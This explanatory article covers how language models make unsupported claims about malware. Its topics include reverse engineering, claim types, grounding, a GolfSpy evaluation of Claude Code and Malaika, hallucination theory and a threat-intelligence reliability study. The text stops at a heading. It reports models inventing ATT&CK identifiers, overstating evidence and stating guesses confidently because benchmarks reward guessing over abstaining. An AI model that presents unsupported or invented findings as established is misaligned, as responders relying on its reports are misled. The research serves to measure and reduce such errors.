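# Unsupported malware claims by language models, and grounding them in reverse-engineering tools and threat intelligence

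## What analysts claim about malware and the evidence they need

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the people whose computers run it. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment, infostealers copy passwords, and remote access trojans let an outsider control the machine. When a security team finds a suspicious program, called a sample, an analyst examines it and records conclusions: the program is malicious, it restarts at every login, it contacts a certain server, it belongs to a known family, a certain group runs it. Each of these is a malware claim, a statement about a program that evidence could support or refute. Administrators use these claims to block addresses, and responders use them to search the rest of the network for the same traces.

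Analysts increasingly use large language models for part of this work. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, a survey by Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025), covers models that summarise malicious code, explain its functions and sort samples into families. A general-purpose model will also answer questions about a sample when nobody has given it any part of that sample. Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026), who present a system for analysing Windows malware in *LCC-LLM*, warn that invented traces, wrong technique labels and unsupported family names can mislead the people responding to an incident. A claim is unsupported if the evidence available to the model does not establish it, whether or not it is true. Grounding addresses this problem by tying each claim to evidence outside the model's memory that a reader can inspect. The evidence needed depends on the claim and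 on what an analyst can extract from the file.

### How an analyst examines a sample

Analysts rarely have a malware program's source code, so they start from a compiled file of processor instructions and data. Reverse engineering is the process of working out what the program does from that file. On Windows, the file is usually in the Portable Executable (PE) format. Its headers record the processor type, the time of compilation and the point where execution begins. After the headers come sections, some containing machine code and others containing constants and text. An import table lists the Windows functions the program uses, such as those for opening a file or sending a web request.

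Static analysis reads the file without running it. Zeltser's *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis* puts the quickest checks early: embedded strings, header details and hashes. A string is readable text, such as a file path or a web address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the file's bytes. The functions a program imports suggest what it can do, but it may never call them. It may also look up other functions while running, so a missing import doesn't rule out a capability.

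Reading the code itself takes longer, between hours and weeks per file for an experienced analyst. A disassembler translates machine code into readable processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something close to the original source. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this goes wrong. A simple disassembler decodes bytes one after another, so it tries to decode embedded data as code, and one wrong byte can make it misread where the real instructions begin. Ghidra and IDA Pro, the tools most reverse engineers use, repeatedly refine their first guess, but some ambiguity remains. The analyst therefore has to watch for tool artefacts, which are features of the output that the tool introduced and the sample does not have.

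Dynamic analysis runs a sample and records what it does, usually in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that logs activity. Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026), in *What Malware Actually Does*, ran 6,835 malicious and 1,212 harmless programs in the open-source sandbox CAPEv2. They recorded the processes each program started, the files and registry keys (entries in Windows' database of settings) it touched, the Windows functions it called and the servers it contacted. Only 1,793 of the malicious programs, about a quarter, left a trace with at least two different function calls. Among samples of the infostealer Vidar, 61 of 65 did. None of the 200 samples of the Phorpiex family did, because they briefly checked their surroundings and quit within seconds. A recorded action is good evidence that the program took it, at least in that environment, but a lack of recorded activity is poor evidence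 that a program is harmless.

Malware authors also hide evidence from static tools. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small stub that unpacks it into memory at launch. Until the analyst unpacks the file, it may show only a few strings and two imports, the Windows functions a program needs to find all the others. Obfuscation keeps the program's function but makes its code hard to follow, for example by inserting instructions that do nothing. Raff and colleagues note that some malware authors pad the file until it is too big for the tools.

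### The kinds of claim

The verdict "malicious" is among the hardest claims to check. It rests on several established behaviours and a judgement about their purpose. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype in which language models operate decompilers and other analysis tools. Its developers point out that no program can automatically confirm such a verdict, whereas a test suite can at least partly confirm that new code works. Some harmless software is also protected against reverse engineering, and even skilled experts may disagree on the right label.

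Claims about behaviour rest more directly on the file itself. In one sample, Project Ire found a function that listed the running processes and terminated those whose names matched security products such as "avp.exe". Such code shows what the program will do if execution reaches it, while a sandbox log shows what the program did in one run. Project Ire also mistook a function in the same sample for a defence against debuggers, the tools analysts use to step through a running program. A checking tool flagged that claim as unsupported, and the developers later corrected the decompiler rules that had led to it.

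An indicator is a checkable trace of an attack, such as a file hash, domain, IP address or registry key. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A hash identifies one exact file with practically no false alarms, but the attacker can change it by recompiling. IP addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. The attacker's tools and methods are the hardest to change, but harmless software may look the same. An analyst can confirm from the file or the sandbox log that a trace exists, but needs context to tell whether it signals an attack. A cloud provider reassigns an IP address from one customer to the next, and the hash of a commercial remote administration tool may point to an intruder in one company and to the support desk in another. Some indicators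 are not in the file at all. The Android malware Flubot, for example, computes 25,000 candidate server names a month, and an analyst has to run or reconstruct the algorithm to obtain them.

Technique mapping labels an observed behaviour with an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attacker techniques. The analyst needs evidence that the behaviour occurred and that it fits the entry's definition. Andam and colleagues report a sample that started processes named "svchost.exe" and "dllhost.exe", and they map this to T1036, masquerading. Both names belong to real Windows programs, so the names alone do not show whether the malware launched impostors or the genuine programs. Other malware starts the genuine programs to hide code inside them, which ATT&CK classifies as process injection, T1055.

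Family identification assigns a sample to a named group of related malware. To support the claim, an analyst must compare the sample with verified members of the family and find a shared feature that other programs lack, such as distinctive code or a configuration format. Similar imports are weaker evidence. Two files with the same import-table hash import the same functions in the same order, but they may be unrelated programs that went through the same packer. General activity in a sandbox is weaker still. A classifier that Andam and colleagues trained on counts of processes, registry accesses and similar activity identified the right family for 69% of test samples across 24 families. It did very well on NanoCore but scored near zero on IcedID. Security companies also use different names for the same family.

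Actor attribution names the group or state behind malware or a campaign, and most of its evidence lies outside the sample. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group breaks into a US military computer through a woman's home computer in Arkansas. The victim's logs lead to the Arkansas computer, but an IP address doesn't identify the man in Greece or anyone who may have sent him. To identify them, investigators need other sources, such as human and signals intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators combine evidence about the attacker's methods, malware and servers with analysis of the attacker's intent.

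### An invented sample

The following Windows program does not exist. Its address comes from a range reserved for documentation, so it belongs to no real server.

**updchk.exe** (invented): a PE file, not packed.

- Strings: `Software\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Run`, `UpdChk`, `/gate.php`
- Network address, also stored as a string: `203.0.113.45`
- Imported functions: `RegSetValueExA` (writes a registry value), `InternetConnectA` and `HttpSendRequestA` (contact a web server), `GetAsyncKeyState` (tests whether a key is down), `IsDebuggerPresent` (tests for a debugger)

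Windows starts every program listed under the Run registry key when the user logs in. The Run key, the web functions and the key test together suggest a keylogger that survives a restart and sends what it records to a server, but the whole list would fit a game's update checker equally well. Games read the keyboard, updaters start at login and fetch web pages, and Microsoft's compiler adds the debugger test to many ordinary programs.

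| Claim about updchk.exe | Does the list establish it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the address 203.0.113.45 | Yes | The bytes in the file |
| It starts itself at login | No | Code that writes its own path under the Run key, or a sandbox log of that write |
| It records keystrokes | No | Code that tests keys repeatedly and stores the results |
| It uses ATT&CK technique T1547.001 (Run keys) | No | The write to the Run key, checked against the entry's definition |
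| 203.0.113.45 is an attacker's control server | No | Code or traffic showing that the program takes orders from it, and knowledge of who controls it |
| It is malicious | No | Established behaviours and a judgement of their purpose |
| It belongs to a particular family | No | Distinctive code or configuration shared with verified samples |
| A particular group runs it | No | Evidence about servers, operators and motives from outside the file |

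The list does not include the file's hash. An analyst with the file could compute the hash in a moment, but nobody can work it out from strings and imports, so any hash a model supplied from this list would be made up.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. A closed-book answer draws only on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its numerical weights. The model may have learned a good deal about a malware family that researchers have described for years, but nothing about a file compiled after training ended.

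Tool calling lets the model work from the sample. The software around the model describes the available tools in the prompt. The model writes a structured request, for example to decompile one function. The software then runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt for the model to continue from. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, connected two models to IDA Pro this way through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Decompiled code quickly filled the prompt. When the software running the smaller, local model cut the text to fit, the model invented findings or stopped halfway. The researchers also left out of their request that the file was malicious, because with that hint the model treated every function as malicious.

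A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages Z relevant to a question x, usually by turning the question and the documents into vectors and picking the closest matches. It gives these passages to the model, which then generates its answer y according to P(y | x, Z), in the notation of Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues, instead of the closed-book P(y | x). For malware, the collection might hold threat reports, lists of indicators or the ATT&CK catalogue, so retrieval can supply knowledge that no tool could extract from the file, such as which campaign used an address last month.

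### Counting errors, and what they cost

Tests of such systems often measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model reported. If a sample has ten true indicators and a model reports eight, of which six are correct, its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On a public set of Windows drivers, Project Ire reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify, its precision was 0.89, but its recall fell to 0.26, so it missed about three quarters of the malware.

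Precision also depends on how common malware is among the files. In that harder test, Project Ire wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. If the same rates held for 10,000 files of which 100 were malicious, it would detect 26 of the malicious files and wrongly flag 396 harmless ones, a precision of about 6%.

If a false alarm leads a team to block 203.0.113.45 as a control server, and the address belongs to a shared web host, employees lose access to every legitimate site on that host. An invented hash can cause a team to miss an infection, because the team searches its computers for a file that doesn't exist, finds nothing and concludes that the network is clean. If a wrong family name leads responders to mistake an infostealer for a cryptocurrency miner, they will delete it but leave the stolen passwords in use. Naming the wrong actor can cause harm beyond the victim, since governments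 rely on attribution to decide whom to punish, as Lin describes.

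## Unsupported, fabricated and false claims told apart

Suppose a model reads the strings and imports of updchk.exe and reports that the program records keystrokes. An analyst then decompiles the file and finds a loop that tests every key and saves the results. The model's claim was true, but the strings and imports did not establish it. Support depends on the evidence the model had when it answered, so a claim can gain support as tool output arrives. Its truth depends on the sample and stays the same.

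Evidence establishes a claim if a competent analyst, with only that evidence and general knowledge of the field, would accept the claim and could point to the part of the evidence that settles it. This standard does not require certainty, so an established claim can still be false.

| | True of updchk.exe | False of updchk.exe |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A sandbox log shows the program writing its path under the Run key, and it did | The log shows that write, but a logging fault credited updchk.exe with another program's action |
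| **Unsupported** | The model infers keylogging from one import, and the code later confirms it | The model makes the same inference, and the program is a game's updater |

A fabricated claim is an unsupported claim whose content has no source. The keystroke claim is not fabricated, because it started from a real import. A fabricated claim can be true by luck, and the odds depend on how many alternatives there are. A model that makes up "it contacts a web server" will often be right, because much malware does. An invented SHA-256 hash will practically never match a real file, because there are 2^256 possible values.

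### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Research on automatic summaries makes a similar distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which trained readers compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. A summary is faithful if the article supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is correct. The paper calls unsupported content hallucination, which is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the article and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. For an article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London, one model's summary gave the year of the election as 2016. The year was correct and also appeared in the journalist's own summary, but nothing in the article supported it. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

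For a malware claim, the source is tool output and retrieved documents instead of a news article being summarized. An invented hash is then an extrinsic hallucination, and a misread import is close to an intrinsic one. Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are correct and improve the summary. That is reasonable for news, where a reader can look up the year of an election. But a responder who doubts a malware family name may have to repeat the analysis to check it, since correct and incorrect additions can't be told apart by their wording.

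Later surveys define factuality and faithfulness slightly differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination as incorrect content and a faithfulness hallucination as content that diverges from the prompt or the context provided, and describes the field's categories as overlapping and unsettled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides factuality hallucinations into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications. If a model is given no context about a malware sample and guesses correctly, its answer could count as neither a factuality nor a faithfulness hallucination.

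*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a statement s as a hallucination, even if it is correct, when no example x in the training data X supports it (∀x ∈ X: x ⊭ s, where ⊭ means "does not support"). Training data contain nothing about a new file, so a claim c about malware has to be checked against the evidence E that a reader can inspect, and it is unsupported if E ⊭ c.

### Kinds of unsupported claim

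**An identifier that does not exist.** In ATT&CK, digits after a dot mark a sub-technique, a more specific variant of a technique. If a model labels the login behaviour of updchk.exe T1547.099, a reader who looks up T1547 will find no such variant. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) gives made-up CVE identifiers as another example. A real CVE identifier is the public number for a known software flaw. Nonexistent identifiers are the easiest errors to catch, because a program can compare each identifier with the catalogue.

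A model can infer more than its evidence supports. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assigns ATT&CK techniques to published malware reports. For a report on malware called Medusa, the model accepted T1048, which covers sending stolen data over a different protocol from the one that carries the attacker's commands. The passage it cited described data theft but named no protocol. A later check in the system rejected the claim.

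A claim that an Android app steals text messages is unsupported if the only evidence is the app's declared permission to read them, because ordinary messaging apps need the same permission. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence needed to establish message theft in a real sample. One function extracts the sender and text of each incoming message, packs them into a request and places it in a queue. A background task later sends the request to a server. Android itself starts that task, so an analyst who follows only direct function calls will not find the connection.

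A model can make false claims because its knowledge is outdated. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, split the category Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April 2026. A model trained earlier may still use the old category. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that Stealth kept the old number, TA0005, so checking only that the number exists won't reveal that it now covers fewer behaviours. Old knowledge can also become correct again. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the mobile catalogue once more includes "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", a technique last seen in version 11. A model that learned the technique had been withdrawn is now wrong, though a model with even older knowledge would be right by accident.

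**A real source cited for something it does not say.** She and colleagues also ran several existing systems on a Trend Micro report about the njRAT worm. One of them, CTIKG, which extracts facts from long reports in many small steps, assigned the technique T1566.001, a malicious email attachment, based on a sentence about a file arriving on the computer. Trend Micro's analysts had written that they did not know how the file arrived. CTIKG also took a sentence about sending stolen information to a server as evidence that the malware had archived the data first. A check that only confirms that the cited passage exists would accept both claims. She and colleagues acknowledge that their own system's checks also confirm only that a citation leads to a real passage, not that an expert would find the passage sufficient.

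### The GolfSpy case

GolfSpy is Android spyware. Trend Micro's *Mobile cyberespionage campaign Bouncing Golf affects Middle East* describes how attackers hid it in repackaged copies of ordinary apps and infected more than 660 devices. MITRE's *GolfSpy (S0421)* lists 17 techniques for it, all from that one report.

Qian and colleagues tested two systems on a GolfSpy sample, a prayer app with spyware inside. In their own system, Malaika, one agent proposes behaviours and another reviews the evidence. The other system was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Opus 4.7 with added instructions for analysing Android malware. Each system reported 8 techniques that matched the documented list for the GolfSpy family. Claude Code also reported 9 that did not match, for a precision of 47% (8 out of 17), while Malaika reported 3, for a precision of 73% (8 out of 11). The researchers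 then checked every claim against the sample by hand and recorded why each of the 12 unmatched claims had counted as wrong.

| System | Technique reported | What the sample contains | Why it counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | T1437.002 | Commands sent over a socket connection | No such technique |
| Claude Code | T1521.001, encrypted channel | Server strings disguised with Base64 and XOR | Over-read: light obfuscation |
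| Claude Code | T1541, foreground persistence | A 1,200-second timer that restarts a service | Over-read: not a foreground service |
| Claude Code | T1626.001, device administrator rights | Requests for SMS, camera, location and other permissions | Over-read: these do not grant administrator rights |
| Claude Code | T1644, out-of-band data | Media files in hidden folders on the phone | Over-read: local storage, not a channel |
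| Claude Code | T1577, compromised application executable | Spyware embedded in a prayer app | Borderline: the entry concerns altering another app |
| Claude Code | T1422, network configuration discovery | A check of the network before uploading | Real, missing from the list |
| Claude Code | T1437.001, web protocols | Uploads by HTTP POST | Real, listed only as exfiltration |
| Claude Code | T1655.001, masquerading | A prayer app as disguise | Real, missing from the list |
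| Malaika | T1417.002, capture of on-screen input | A request for permission to draw over other apps | Permission only |
| Malaika | T1623, command interpreter | Code that selects in-app actions from socket commands | Over-read: no shell commands |
| Malaika | T1603, scheduled task | A system alarm that repeats background services | Real, missing from the list |

Only one of the 12, T1437.002, is fabricated. MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol* (2017) gives T1437 a single sub-technique, T1437.001. But the socket connection that Claude Code found does exist in the sample, and Trend Micro had described one in its report. Malaika found the same command protocol and stretched an existing technique to cover it. A report that stated "the app takes commands over a socket" separately from "this is T1437.002" would have let a reader keep the first claim and delete the second.

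Six of the 12 claims overstate real evidence. One of them, that the sample uses an encrypted channel, may still be true. Claude Code based it on lightly disguised strings, which fit ATT&CK's entry for obfuscated information, T1406. Trend Micro found that GolfSpy encrypts stolen data before sending it, using XOR, a simple operation that combines the data with a key. Whether that counts as an encrypted channel depends on how strictly one reads ATT&CK's entry for that technique. Even if it counts, the strings do not establish the claim.

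Another four are faults of the answer key. Trend Micro described three of these behaviours in its report. It wrote that the apps posed as news, communication and reference apps, but MITRE records this masquerading under the group Bouncing Golf, not the program GolfSpy, so a list built from the program's entry lacks it. GolfSpy also fetches commands over HTTP, but the entry lists HTTP only for sending data out. The entry includes network information under the broader technique of collecting system information. The fourth behaviour, the repeating alarm, came from the sample's code.

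If these four count as correct, precision rises to 11 out of 17 (65%) for Claude Code and 9 out of 11 (82%) for Malaika, and Malaika's lead shrinks from 26 percentage points to 17. Of the eight claims still in dispute, six overstate what real evidence shows, one is borderline and one contains an invented number. This is a single sample, and Malaika's developers judged the claims, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

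Incomplete answer keys can distort a score much more than this. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their system on two samples for which experts had published reports. The system reported 30 techniques, of which only 6 were in the reports. Human analysts examined the other 24 and confirmed 21, which brought precision to 90%. Scored against the reports alone, it would have been 20%, because the experts had recorded only some of what the programs did.

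A family-wide list can also make a wrong claim look right. As Xuan and colleagues point out, samples of the same family may use different techniques, so a model can get credit for a behaviour that the file it analysed lacks. For both reasons, a "false positive" in a published test means that a claim did not match the answer key. Someone still has to examine the sample to learn whether the claim was false, and the evidence behind the claim to learn whether it was unsupported.

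### Three hard cases

Suppose a model sees a package called "com.golf" in an Android app and correctly answers "GolfSpy" from memory. Trend Micro's analysts named the campaign after that package, but any developer can call a package "golf", so the name alone leaves the claim unsupported. The model would need to point to something in the file that sets GolfSpy apart. The decoding algorithm and the separator in command strings do not, because Trend Micro found both in malware from another campaign, Domestic Kitten. If a test scored the model against MITRE's list of 17 techniques for the whole family, the model could still recite the list and get a perfect score without reading the code.

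A claim copied from an antivirus label is harder to classify. Trend Micro's scanner detects the GolfSpy malware as AndroidOS_GolfSpy.HRX. If that label is in the prompt, it fully supports the claim "Trend Micro's scanner labels this file GolfSpy". The claim "this file is GolfSpy" also depends on the accuracy of the scanner's rule, which the model has not seen. If the rule is too broad, the model can copy the label correctly and still misidentify the file. The model's report should name the label as its source, because a reader who sees the scanner and the model agree may otherwise count one piece of evidence twice.

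Adding "possibly" to a claim makes it weaker and harder to fault. "updchk.exe possibly records keystrokes" is defensible because the program imports a function that tests keys, but the same could be said of many games. If a model put "possibly" in every sentence, it would hardly ever make an unsupported claim, but a responder could not tell an address found in the file from a guess about who owns it. A hedge is more useful when it identifies the kind of evidence behind the claim. She and colleagues have their system mark whether a report describes behaviour that occurred, something the malware is able to do, or speculation, and keep words such as "can" and "may" instead of changing them to "did". When Trend Micro's analysts linked Bouncing Golf to Domestic Kitten, they wrote that the connection was not definite and listed the shared code and data formats behind it, so readers can judge how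 strong the link is. Hedging does not fix an invented identifier, because "possibly T1437.002" still refers to an entry that does not exist.

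## Why language models state what they cannot support

The technique number that Claude Code invented for GolfSpy, T1437.002, has a valid format. Every ATT&CK number follows that format, so a model can learn it from examples, but no rule predicts which numbers MITRE has assigned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference between patterns and arbitrary facts to explain why models make false statements. It argues that the first stage of training leaves errors on arbitrary facts, and that later stages fail to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

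### Errors that remain after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors such a model generates to how well it separates true statements from false ones. Suppose a test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible false statements. If the model sorts a share err_iiv of the mixture wrongly, then the share of false statements in its own output is at least

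err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it classifies as valid and their true share of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. If the model misclassifies 10% of the mixture and the last two terms are close to zero, at least 20% of what it generates is false.

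For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in training. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of all other answers. There is only one way to write that answer, "I don't know" never counts as an error, and later questions come from the same distribution as those in training. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

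err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of examples that occur once in a sample approximates the chance that the next example will be new. The model has no information about the answer to a new question. But a base model imitates how often its training text gives an answer instead of admitting ignorance, so it often answers anyway, and nearly all the possible answers are wrong.

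Ransomware, for example, usually adds an extension to the names of the files it encrypts. Suppose each family's extension is three random letters, which gives 17,576 possible extensions. Suppose also that the training text contains N statements pairing a family's name with its extension, and that a fifth of them concern a family mentioned only once, so sr is 20%.

| Training statements (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate if δ = 0 |
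|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | No guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5% | 18.5% |

The theorem guarantees nothing for a subject as small as ransomware extensions, but the singleton rate is still a reasonable estimate of how often a question will concern a family the model has never seen. Real extensions are also less random than the theorem assumes. For example, WannaCry added .WNCRY to file names, and a model could guess part of that from the family's name.

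The idea predates the 2025 paper. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a bound for models that make statements without being asked a question and cannot abstain. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound becomes empty once the training corpus is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

None of these bounds makes false statements inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it would imitate ordinary text very poorly, so its δ would be large.

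Rarity doesn't explain every invented identifier either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that models often invent book and article references, although real ones tend to appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network simply stores such titles less reliably than a database does. The same probably applies to common ATT&CK numbers, which security companies repeat in many reports.

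### When guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more helpful and accurate, and they compare versions on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same score as a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know", so even a wild guess raises its expected score.

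A test can discourage this by deducting L points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this rule to a model with a 30% chance of naming the right malware family.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays above | Average score for the 30% guess |
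|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

The penalty can reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice. If a correct family name saves a responder one hour and a wrong one wastes nine, the model should name a family only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. An invented hash is almost certain to be wrong, so it loses points under any penalty, but it loses none if wrong answers aren't penalized.

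Kalai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test because it abstained.

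They then tried a simple remedy on four leading models, having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score under a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but they did not train models under different scoring rules, so how much of a released model's guessing comes from this incentive remains unknown.

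### Why malware questions invite guesses

A model can easily learn that a SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, so an invented hash looks like a real one. But the characters follow no pattern that the model could learn, and many hashes appear in only one report.

New malware violates the theorem's assumption that later questions resemble those in training. Analysts often need help with a program because nobody has described it yet, and a low singleton rate for older families does not make a model's claims about that program more reliable.

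Some problems are too hard for any model to solve. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, which no known algorithm can do in a reasonable time if the encryption is strong. Malware may encrypt its server addresses. A model that sees only the encrypted bytes can only guess the addresses, but an analyst can run the program's own decryption routine to read them.

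The style of published reports probably adds to the problem. Security companies publish what they find and seldom write a report just to say they could not identify a sample. In the theorem, each question has a fixed probability of getting an answer in the training text instead of an abstention, and a base model learns to match it. If reports rarely admit ignorance about a family, the model will rarely do so either. Kalai and colleagues did not test this on security text, and some reports do hedge, as Trend Micro's did about the link between Bouncing Golf and Domestic Kitten. Misleading tool output can also lead to a false claim, even if the model reads it correctly.

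### Calibration, and a test on threat reports

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Researchers sort the answers into groups b by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

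ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model names ten families with 90% confidence and six are correct, the ECE is 0.30. Perfect calibration gives 0.

Calibration alone does not stop a model from stating guesses as facts. A perfectly calibrated base model might give each day of the year a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, and then output one date without showing the reader how unlikely it is to be right. Further training can also damage calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning.

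Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured the accuracy, consistency and calibration of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on security questions. They used 350 threat reports on campaigns by 86 attacker groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569.

In the extraction task, the model read a report and returned the attacker group, the campaign (the group's name and a start date), the CVE identifiers of the flaws the group had exploited, and the attack vector (the way in, such as a malicious attachment). In the memory task, the model received only a group's name and description and had to supply the group's goals, type (such as criminal or state-run), country, exploited CVEs and attack vectors. The researchers tried each task without examples, with a few worked examples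 in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (further training on correct answers). They set aside 70% of the data for examples and fine-tuning and tested those two versions on the rest. The table gives the range across the three models in per cent. "Both" means precision and recall were equal.

| Task and item | Measure | No examples | Examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: group | Both | 87–89 | 82–84 | 68–80 |
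| Extraction: campaign | Both | 72–77 | 69–73 | 58–61 |
| Extraction: CVEs | Precision | 67–72 | 74–79 | 71–81 |
| | Recall | 87–90 | 89–92 | 63–69 |
| Extraction: attack vectors | Precision | 53–68 | 44–71 | 69–89 |
| | Recall | 74–83 | 77–85 | 65–84 |
| Memory: goals | Both | 72–85 | 83–96 | 84–96 |
| Memory: type | Both | 2–50 | 36–54 | 40–44 |
| Memory: country | Precision | 70–78 | 56–81 | 60–68 |
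| | Recall | 70–78 | 56–71 | 60–68 |
| Memory: CVEs | Precision | 10–21 | 8–24 | 0–17 |
| | Recall | 6–17 | 7–24 | 0–36 |
| Memory: attack vectors | Precision | 22–37 | 20–37 | 52–100 |
| | Recall | 52–58 | 51–75 | 9–84 |

The benefit of giving a model a document is clearest for CVE identifiers. Without examples, about 70% of the identifiers the models extracted from a report were correct, compared with 10% to 21% of those they supplied from memory. The tasks differ somewhat, since the first concerns a single campaign and the second a group's whole history, but the gap is very large. The gap also fits the statistical argument, because CVE numbers are arbitrary, while a group's goals come from a short list of options.

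The models made errors even when they had the report. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups, or flaws that the same group exploited elsewhere. Mezzi and colleagues think the models confused these with the right answers. They also blame the length of the reports, because earlier studies reported precision of 83% to 89% on inputs of 18 to 106 words. Those studies used other data and models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

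Examples and fine-tuning had mixed effects in Mezzi and colleagues' results, although they conclude that both bring little benefit. Examples raised the precision of CVE extraction for all three models but lowered the scores for identifying the group. Gemini's score for identifying a group's type rose from 2% to 54% with examples. A few examples cannot have taught it the types of dozens of other groups, so its low score without them probably came from using the wrong set of labels. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's precision on extracted attack vectors from 68% to 89% but reduced all three models' scores for groups and campaigns. The fine-tuned results need caution because the values for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical in all 27 places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set may be a copy of the other.

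To test consistency, the researchers repeated each prompt ten times with settings that should give the same output every time. Scores still varied by up to 3 percentage points in extraction and 6 in the memory task. Individual answers may have varied more than these overall scores, because a model could list different wrong CVEs in each run and still get the same score.

Calibration could be measured only for GPT-4o, because the other two services did not reveal the probabilities of the words they generated. Without examples, its expected calibration error (ECE) in extraction ranged from 0.13 for attack vectors to 0.28 for CVEs. Giving it examples increased the error for all four extraction items, including CVEs, which rose to 0.35. Fine-tuning lowered the error for CVEs to 0.18 but nearly doubled it for campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48. In the memory task, the fine-tuned model got no CVEs right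 and had an ECE of 0.91, so it was highly confident in wrong identifiers, and a security team that filtered answers by the model's confidence would have let them through.

### What has improved since

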